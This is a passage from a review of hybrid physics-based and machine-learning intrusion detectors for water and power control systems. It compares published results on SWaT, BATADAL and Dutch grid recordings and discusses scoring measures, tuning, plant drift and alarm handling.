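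Both detectors learn from normal data, so this compares two learned detectors fed by a physical model. The model's residuals were useless for detecting these attacks, but its state estimates were useful to PCA. Running the same PCA on the raw measurements would show how much the estimates contributed.

In another experiment, Hoque and colleagues did find a large gain. They trained a classifier on network features, on physical residuals or on both, and set each version to the same 5% false alarm target. With network features alone, the classifier detected every attack that disturbed the message traffic but only 6% of crude false readings. With residuals alone, it detected 99% of the crude false readings but only 6% of the traffic attacks. The actual false alarm rate was also about 6%, so each of these versions did no better than guessing on the other kind of attack. With both, the classifier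 detected every attack of either kind.

This result was almost guaranteed, because the researchers simulated the traffic and designed each attack to leave traces in only one kind of data. It does illustrate that a combination can work well when each source of data contains evidence that the other lacks. Neither source revealed false readings that fit the grid's equations. The combined classifier flagged 6% of them, which is again the false alarm rate.

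### Two detectors in a live exercise

In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote the attacks themselves or knew them beforehand. A 2021 exercise at SWaT avoided this problem by inviting outside teams to attack the plant while several detectors ran. *AICrit* (Raman and Mathur, 2023) compares two of those detectors.

The learned one, AICrit, includes a model from an earlier paper in which Raman and Mathur proposed a "hybrid physics-based data-driven framework". For the first tank, the model has the form

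$$\text{level}_{t+1} = f(\text{level}_t,\ \text{inflow}_t,\ \text{outflow}_t).$$

An engineer uses knowledge of the plant to choose which signals go into the equation, and a neural network learns the function *f* from normal data. A CUSUM test then accumulates the difference between predicted and reported levels. Unlike a mass balance, the network can learn that a valve opens slowly, but its predictions may not conserve water. Physics and learning share one equation, so neither has a separate score to compare with the combination's. AICrit adds forecasters that use only a sensor's past values, and rules that a program learned about when valves and pumps should switch.

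The other detector, DAD, uses invariants that experts wrote from the plant's design documents and control programs. The teams launched 27 attacks, and AICrit detected 23 with no false alarms. Raman and Mathur exclude two attacks that had no effect on the process and one made after the intruders had disabled the server supplying the detectors' data. Each detector detected 23 of the remaining 24 attacks, or 95.8%.

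Raising an alarm whenever either detector did could therefore have caught at most one more attack than each detector caught alone. Both detectors also lost their data when the server went down, and no way of combining their outputs would have helped then.

Twenty-four attacks are too few to show that the detectors are equally good in general. DAD had been developed for years on this one plant, and AICrit used design knowledge as well as data. Still, nobody could have tuned either detector to attacks that outside teams had not yet launched, and combining the two would have added almost nothing to either one alone.

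### The comparisons side by side

The scores below use different measures, so they are comparable only within a row. If a study tested several learned detectors, the table gives the one that scored best on the measure shown.

| Study | Data | Physics alone | Learning alone | Combined | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruben and colleagues | Simulated 118-bus grid | AUC 0.94 | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.97 | Random errors instead of coordinated attacks |
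| Wolsing and colleagues | SWaT, 36 attacks | eTaF1 0.386 | eTaF1 0.556 | 0.667 with weights tuned on the test attacks, 0.485 with the best simple vote | Only one of eight detectors checks invariants |
| Homaei and colleagues | BATADAL | F1 0.946 | F1 0.930 | F1 0.979 | Trained on labelled attacks, no false alarm rates, weak physics baseline |
| *Physics-Informed Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* | Lenze data | Not tested | F1 0.992 | F1 0.962 at best | No attacks, and physics used only in training |
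| Hoque and colleagues | Simulated 118-bus grid, slowest drift | Residuals unchanged | 48% detected | 40% detected | Combines two learned detectors, 50 attacks |
| Hoque and colleagues | Simulated 14-bus grid, traffic attacks and crude false readings | 6% and 99% detected | 100% and 6% detected | 100% of both | Each attack leaves traces in only one kind of data |
| Raman and Mathur | SWaT live exercise, 24 attacks | 95.8% detected | 95.8% detected | Not tested | Learned detector also uses the plant's design |

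## Would the advantage hold in a working plant?

Most of the gains in these comparisons come from simulators and small testbeds, where engineers know the equipment well and few parts have time to wear out. Sceptics expect the gains to shrink in a working plant. Good evidence supports some of their doubts, but researchers have hardly tested hybrid detectors there, so nobody knows how much the gains would shrink.

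### Physical models with errors

The winning BATADAL entry used the same computer model that generated the test data. Taormina and colleagues, who ran the competition, warn that a real utility may have no reliable model of its network. If it has one, the model's pipe roughness or pump curves may be wrong, or it may list a closed valve as open. Demand at every junction was also easier to estimate than it would be in a real town, because C-Town's simulated customers followed much the same pattern in all three data sets. The organisers recommend testing detectors on many simulations with randomly varied demand, tank levels and attacks.

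However, a physics-based check can use a tank's mass balance, which needs far less information than a simulation of all 429 pipes in C-Town, provided that the plant has the necessary meters. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) notes that many older plants lack the sensors needed to estimate their condition in real time. A utility can add meters or calculate the missing values from other readings, but the paper doesn't estimate the cost.

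The hybrid detector by Homaei and colleagues, a neural network, kept an F1 above 0.95 when the assumed pipe roughness was off by 15%. But a closed valve that is listed as open in the physical model is a different kind of error, because it changes where the water can go.

### When the plant changes

Some industrial facilities run for 30 years, according to Wolsing. In that time pumps wear out, pipes leak and customers change their habits. The next table shows how four changes would affect the invented town tank, whose pump normally delivers 20 cubic metres an hour while the town draws 10. The mass balance uses both flow meters, and the learned detector has trained on readings from the previous winter.

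| Change | Mass balance | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Summer demand rises to 14 cubic metres an hour | Still holds | With the pump on, the level rises 0.6 metres an hour instead of 1, which may cause frequent alarms |
| The tank leaks 1 cubic metre an hour | Off by 10 centimetres an hour | The level rises 0.9 metres an hour, probably too small a change to notice |
| A worn pump delivers 18 cubic metres an hour | Still holds, but would be off by 20 centimetres an hour if the model assumed 20 instead of using the meter | The level rises 0.8 metres an hour, which may cause alarms |
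| The inlet meter reads 2% too high | Off by 4 centimetres an hour while the pump runs | Probably no alarm |

A hybrid detector handles summer demand best. The mass balance still holds, so the operator can give the learned detector's alarms a lower priority until someone retrains it. The operator may then miss readings that were falsified to satisfy the mass balance.

If the town can't repair the leak until next month, a classifier that receives the residual can learn to treat a discrepancy of 10 centimetres an hour as normal. The classifier may then also miss a false reading that produces the same discrepancy, until someone repairs the leak and retrains the classifier.

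The meter error is too small to notice in ten minutes. But the pump delivers 240 cubic metres a day, so a test that adds up a day's flow would show 4.8 cubic metres missing. The accumulating tests that catch slow attacks are therefore the most sensitive to small permanent errors.

Neither method can correct the other's error when the same change affects both. If a technician installs a new level sensor and sets the wrong scale, the mass balance fails and the readings look unusual, just as they might in an attack.

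BALLAST provides some evidence that a physics-based check can protect a learned model. The system keeps changing a plant's network addresses to confuse intruders rather than detect them. It uses an LSTM model of SWaT to block any change that might disturb the water treatment. An intruder could corrupt the data on which the LSTM retrains, so Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues added a separate mass balance to check its predictions. After an intruder corrupted the data, attacks succeeded 12.1% of the time with this check and 78.5% without it.

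These tests ran in emulation, not on industrial hardware. The mass balance check also tolerates a discrepancy of 0.35 cubic metres an hour. SWaT's first tank has a floor area of about 1.4 square metres, so that discrepancy amounts to a 25-centimetre change in water level each hour. The tank's low-level and high-level alarms are only 30 centimetres apart. The check can expose a badly corrupted model, but the smaller errors it tolerates could still matter.

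### How little the test data cover

The standard test data can't show how well a hybrid detector would cope with seasonal changes. SWaT's main recording contains seven days of normal operation, and WADI's contains 14. BATADAL covers a full year, but its demand is fairly regular. Even within SWaT's 11-day recording, conditions changed enough that four learned detectors flagged most of the later normal operation.

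Wolsing's dissertation includes a survey, led by Olav Lamberts, of the wider field. It covers 609 papers, published up to the end of 2021, that proposed an intrusion detector for industrial systems. The researchers selected them from 3,046 entries found in four databases. Only a third of the papers used any public data. The most common public data sets were SWaT and the gas pipeline data set that Kus and colleagues used, and about a fifth of all 609 papers used one or both. BATADAL appeared in 1.6% and WADI in 1.0%.

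Of the 609 papers, 509 tested their detector on a single data set. On average, a paper compared its detector with 0.5 others, although at least six earlier papers had used the same data and at least one of the same measures. The survey ends before many of the hybrid detectors discussed here appeared, and the use of public data was rising. Still, claims that hybrid detectors work better "in industrial control systems" are usually based on evidence from one or two plants.

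In *IPAL*, Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2022) examined 53 detectors and found no fundamental reason why most should work only in the industry they were built for. To test this, they converted data from different industrial protocols into a common format, ran existing detectors on new data sets, and concluded that the detectors could work outside their original setting. But a hybrid detector could work at a new plant and still do no better there than one of its parts alone.

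### Counting minutes or counting attacks

The choice of measure can also create an apparent advantage. F1 usually counts every minute or second separately, so a long attack affects the score more than a short one. Suppose a plant suffers one attack of 600 minutes and nine of 20 minutes. Detector A flags every minute of the long attack but misses all nine short ones, and Detector B does the reverse. Neither raises a false alarm.

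| Detector | Attacks detected | Share of attack minutes flagged | F1 | eTaF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 10 | 77% | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| B | 9 of 10 | 23% | 0.38 | 0.95 |

The eTaF1 score reverses the order because its version of recall weights every attack equally, however long it lasts. Its version of precision gives less extra credit the longer an alarm continues. Like F1, eTaF1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

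The same thing happens with real data. Wolsing compared two detectors on SWaT, where a single long attack accounts for 63% of all attack readings. One was the sequence-to-sequence neural network discussed above. The other, TABOR, combines several methods, including a probability model of how readings depend on one another. The neural network missed the long attack, so its recall was much lower than TABOR's, but it caught most of the others. TABOR did much worse on the time-aware measures, though the neural network raised more false alarms.

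This matters for hybrids because a combination could score a higher F1 than either of its parts just by keeping the alarm on longer during one attack, without detecting any more attacks. In Wolsing's survey, 89.8% of the measures used counted each reading separately. Only 16 of the 609 papers used one of the newer time-aware measures, and 157 gave no numerical measure of detection.

Equal weights aren't always right either. A ten-hour attack that empties a reservoir matters more than a one-minute change to a valve, but eTaF1 gives them the same weight in recall. The BATADAL score has a similar problem because it measures delay as a share of an attack's duration. Detecting a two-hour attack after one hour earns the same score as detecting a ten-hour attack after five. Taormina and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest estimating the damage from each attack and how much of it a detector would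 prevent. A waterworks could then compare the price of a second detector with the savings it would bring.

Researchers must also decide when an attack ends. A tank may stay too full long after the intruder has left, and an alarm during that time isn't clearly false. Wolsing ignores false alarms within a minute of an attack, while some other researchers ignore them for an hour afterwards. Ignoring an hour after each of SWaT's 36 attacks could exclude up to 36 hours of a 125-hour test recording, which would make almost any detector look better.

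### Finding settings that work

Published results usually come from detectors with carefully chosen settings. To find out how much the settings matter, Wolsing and his colleagues repeatedly trained TABOR and one of the sequence-to-sequence detector's six neural networks on SWaT with different settings. TABOR's F1 ranged from 0.07 to 0.79, with a median of 0.15, so an engineer who picked settings at random would probably get a nearly useless detector. The neural network's scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.02 compared with 0.14 for TABOR.

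The experiment covers only two detectors on one plant, and its results depend on the ranges of settings the researchers chose. An engineer who understood TABOR would also do better than chance. But according to Wolsing, specialists have failed to reproduce a published detector's results even with its source code.

A hybrid detector is harder to tune. If each of its two parts has three settings with five possible values each, there are 125 versions of each part and 15,625 possible pairs, not counting the ways to combine their alarms. Without recorded attacks, a utility can compare these pairs only by their false alarms, and a detector that never raises an alarm would score perfectly on that measure.

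### Recordings from two Dutch grids

Few researchers have tested their detectors outside testbeds. Testing on live equipment could disrupt a vital service, and security regulations complicate it further. In *Real-world case studies for a process-aware IDS*, Menzel, Hurink and Remke (2025) took an intermediate step by running physics-based checks on recordings from two parts of the Dutch power grid.

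Menzel and colleagues analysed only sensor readings, inserted the attacks into the recordings and used no machine learning. Their study is useful evidence about one half of a hybrid detector under realistic conditions. They did not test whether correlating network traffic with physical measurements reduces false alarms, although Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues cite the study as showing a sharp reduction.

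The first recording covers five days at two medium-voltage stations and a transformer. The second covers five and a half months on a rural line that serves a farm, a house and a large solar roof. The checks compare measurements such as the currents at the two ends of a cable, or the power entering and leaving a transformer.

Menzel and colleagues set the tolerance for each check without using any attacks. They picked the most and least variable days in a period of normal operation and found the limits that would avoid false alarms on each. This gave a strict limit and a loose one for every check. The operator then chooses a value of *α* between 0 and 1:

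$$\text{limit} = \text{strict} + \alpha\,(\text{loose} - \text{strict}).$$

If the strict limit on a calculated current were 40 amperes and the loose one 60, an *α* of 0.5 would set the limit used at 50. For the rural line, limits set from some months' data were tested on data from other months. The next table gives the false alarm rate, averaged over nine checks.

| Months used to set limits | Month tested | Strict limits | Loose limits |
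|---|---|---|---|
| December | January | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| April | May | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| December and April | January | 5.9% | Under 0.1% |
| December and April | May | 9.1% | 1.3% |

Seasons can therefore disturb a physics-based check as well as a learned detector. Although the laws of electricity stay the same, the calculated voltages and currents differed between May and December, and the limits came from past data. Adding April data almost eliminated January's false alarms under the loose limits but had no effect under the strict ones.

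The averages also understate the workload, because an alarm from any of the nine checks needs attention. With the loose December limits, the worst check alone raised false alarms 8.5% of the time in January. If it ran once a minute, it would raise about 122 false alarms a day, although many would probably come in clusters.

The checks detected attacks well when the false values were far from the true ones. Menzel and colleagues changed six readings at one location by 8% up or down, at about a tenth of the time steps, and the checks caught every case on both grids. But at the medium-voltage station, a simple limit on the transformer's voltage alone flagged all 60 altered time steps, so comparing locations added no detections. On the rural line, the basic sensor limits caught 351 of the 437 altered steps, while several checks that combined readings from different places caught them all.

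Replayed readings were much harder to detect. The researchers replaced some of the transformer's readings with old ones, which should upset the balance between the power entering and leaving it. Checking that balance caught only 18 of 58 cases in one test and 20 of 59 in another, partly because the meters on the transformer's two sides recorded at different times. The medium-voltage stations recorded at 12:00, 12:10 and so on, while the meter on the other side recorded at 12:02 and 12:12. Real power changed in those two minutes, so the check needed a wide tolerance. Some replayed values were also so close to the real ones that missing them may have done little harm.

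An earlier version of the system ran at a Dutch substation, where it missed very few attacks and raised few false alarms, according to Menzel and colleagues. That is promising for physics-based checks, but it doesn't show what a learned detector would add. As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have run a hybrid detector alongside each of its parts in a working utility.

### Acting on an alarm

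Whether a hybrid detector helps also depends on the people who answer its alarms. The number of separate alarms often matters more to them than the number of false readings. A five-minute false alarm counts as 300 errors if the detector runs every second, but the operator has to investigate it only once. Wolsing therefore recommends counting each unbroken alarm as one.

Menzel and colleagues suggest dividing alarms into notices, warnings and emergencies. A hybrid detector has more information for sorting them than either of its parts alone, but agreement with the physics shouldn't automatically make an alarm less urgent. Urgency should also depend on how close the plant is to danger. Suppose an intruder has raised the pump's stopping point, and the town tank's level is now 4.6 metres and rising by 1 metre an hour. The mass balance holds, but the tank will overflow in 24 minutes.

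Neural networks are known to raise alarms without a clear reason, which makes the alarms harder to act on. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* describes an extreme case, in which researchers used a large language model to monitor SWaT. Monitoring the whole plant took more than 96 gigabytes of memory. When they applied the model to separate parts of the plant, it raised alarms almost constantly in all but one, and nobody could tell why.

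Even a clear physical explanation may not reveal who or what caused the problem. *Bridging Both Worlds in Semantics and Time* (2023) argues that detectors that monitor only the process raise false alarms on noise and faults because they can't trace a change back to the computer that caused it. Detectors that monitor only the computers can't determine whether an unusual program has affected the plant. The two kinds of evidence are hard to link because they appear on different timescales. A false command takes a fraction of a second to send, but a tank may not overflow until two hours later. The paper's system links the evidence using knowledge of the control process and neural networks with built-in physics, and the paper reports fewer false alarms as a result.

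*Sherlock* (2025), which presents a data set for power grids, gives an example of an attack that network monitoring alone would miss. A manufacturer ships a compromised controller that confirms every command but doesn't carry it out. The messages look normal, but the physical readings show that the commands had no effect. Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, note that past attackers have often targeted both the network and the physical process.

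Taormina and colleagues recommend pairing attack detectors with systems that look for faults in the controllers. A utility that already has a good physics-based check may benefit more from recording the commands each pump receives than from adding a learned detector that uses the same readings as that check, because the record can help distinguish a jammed pump from a false command.
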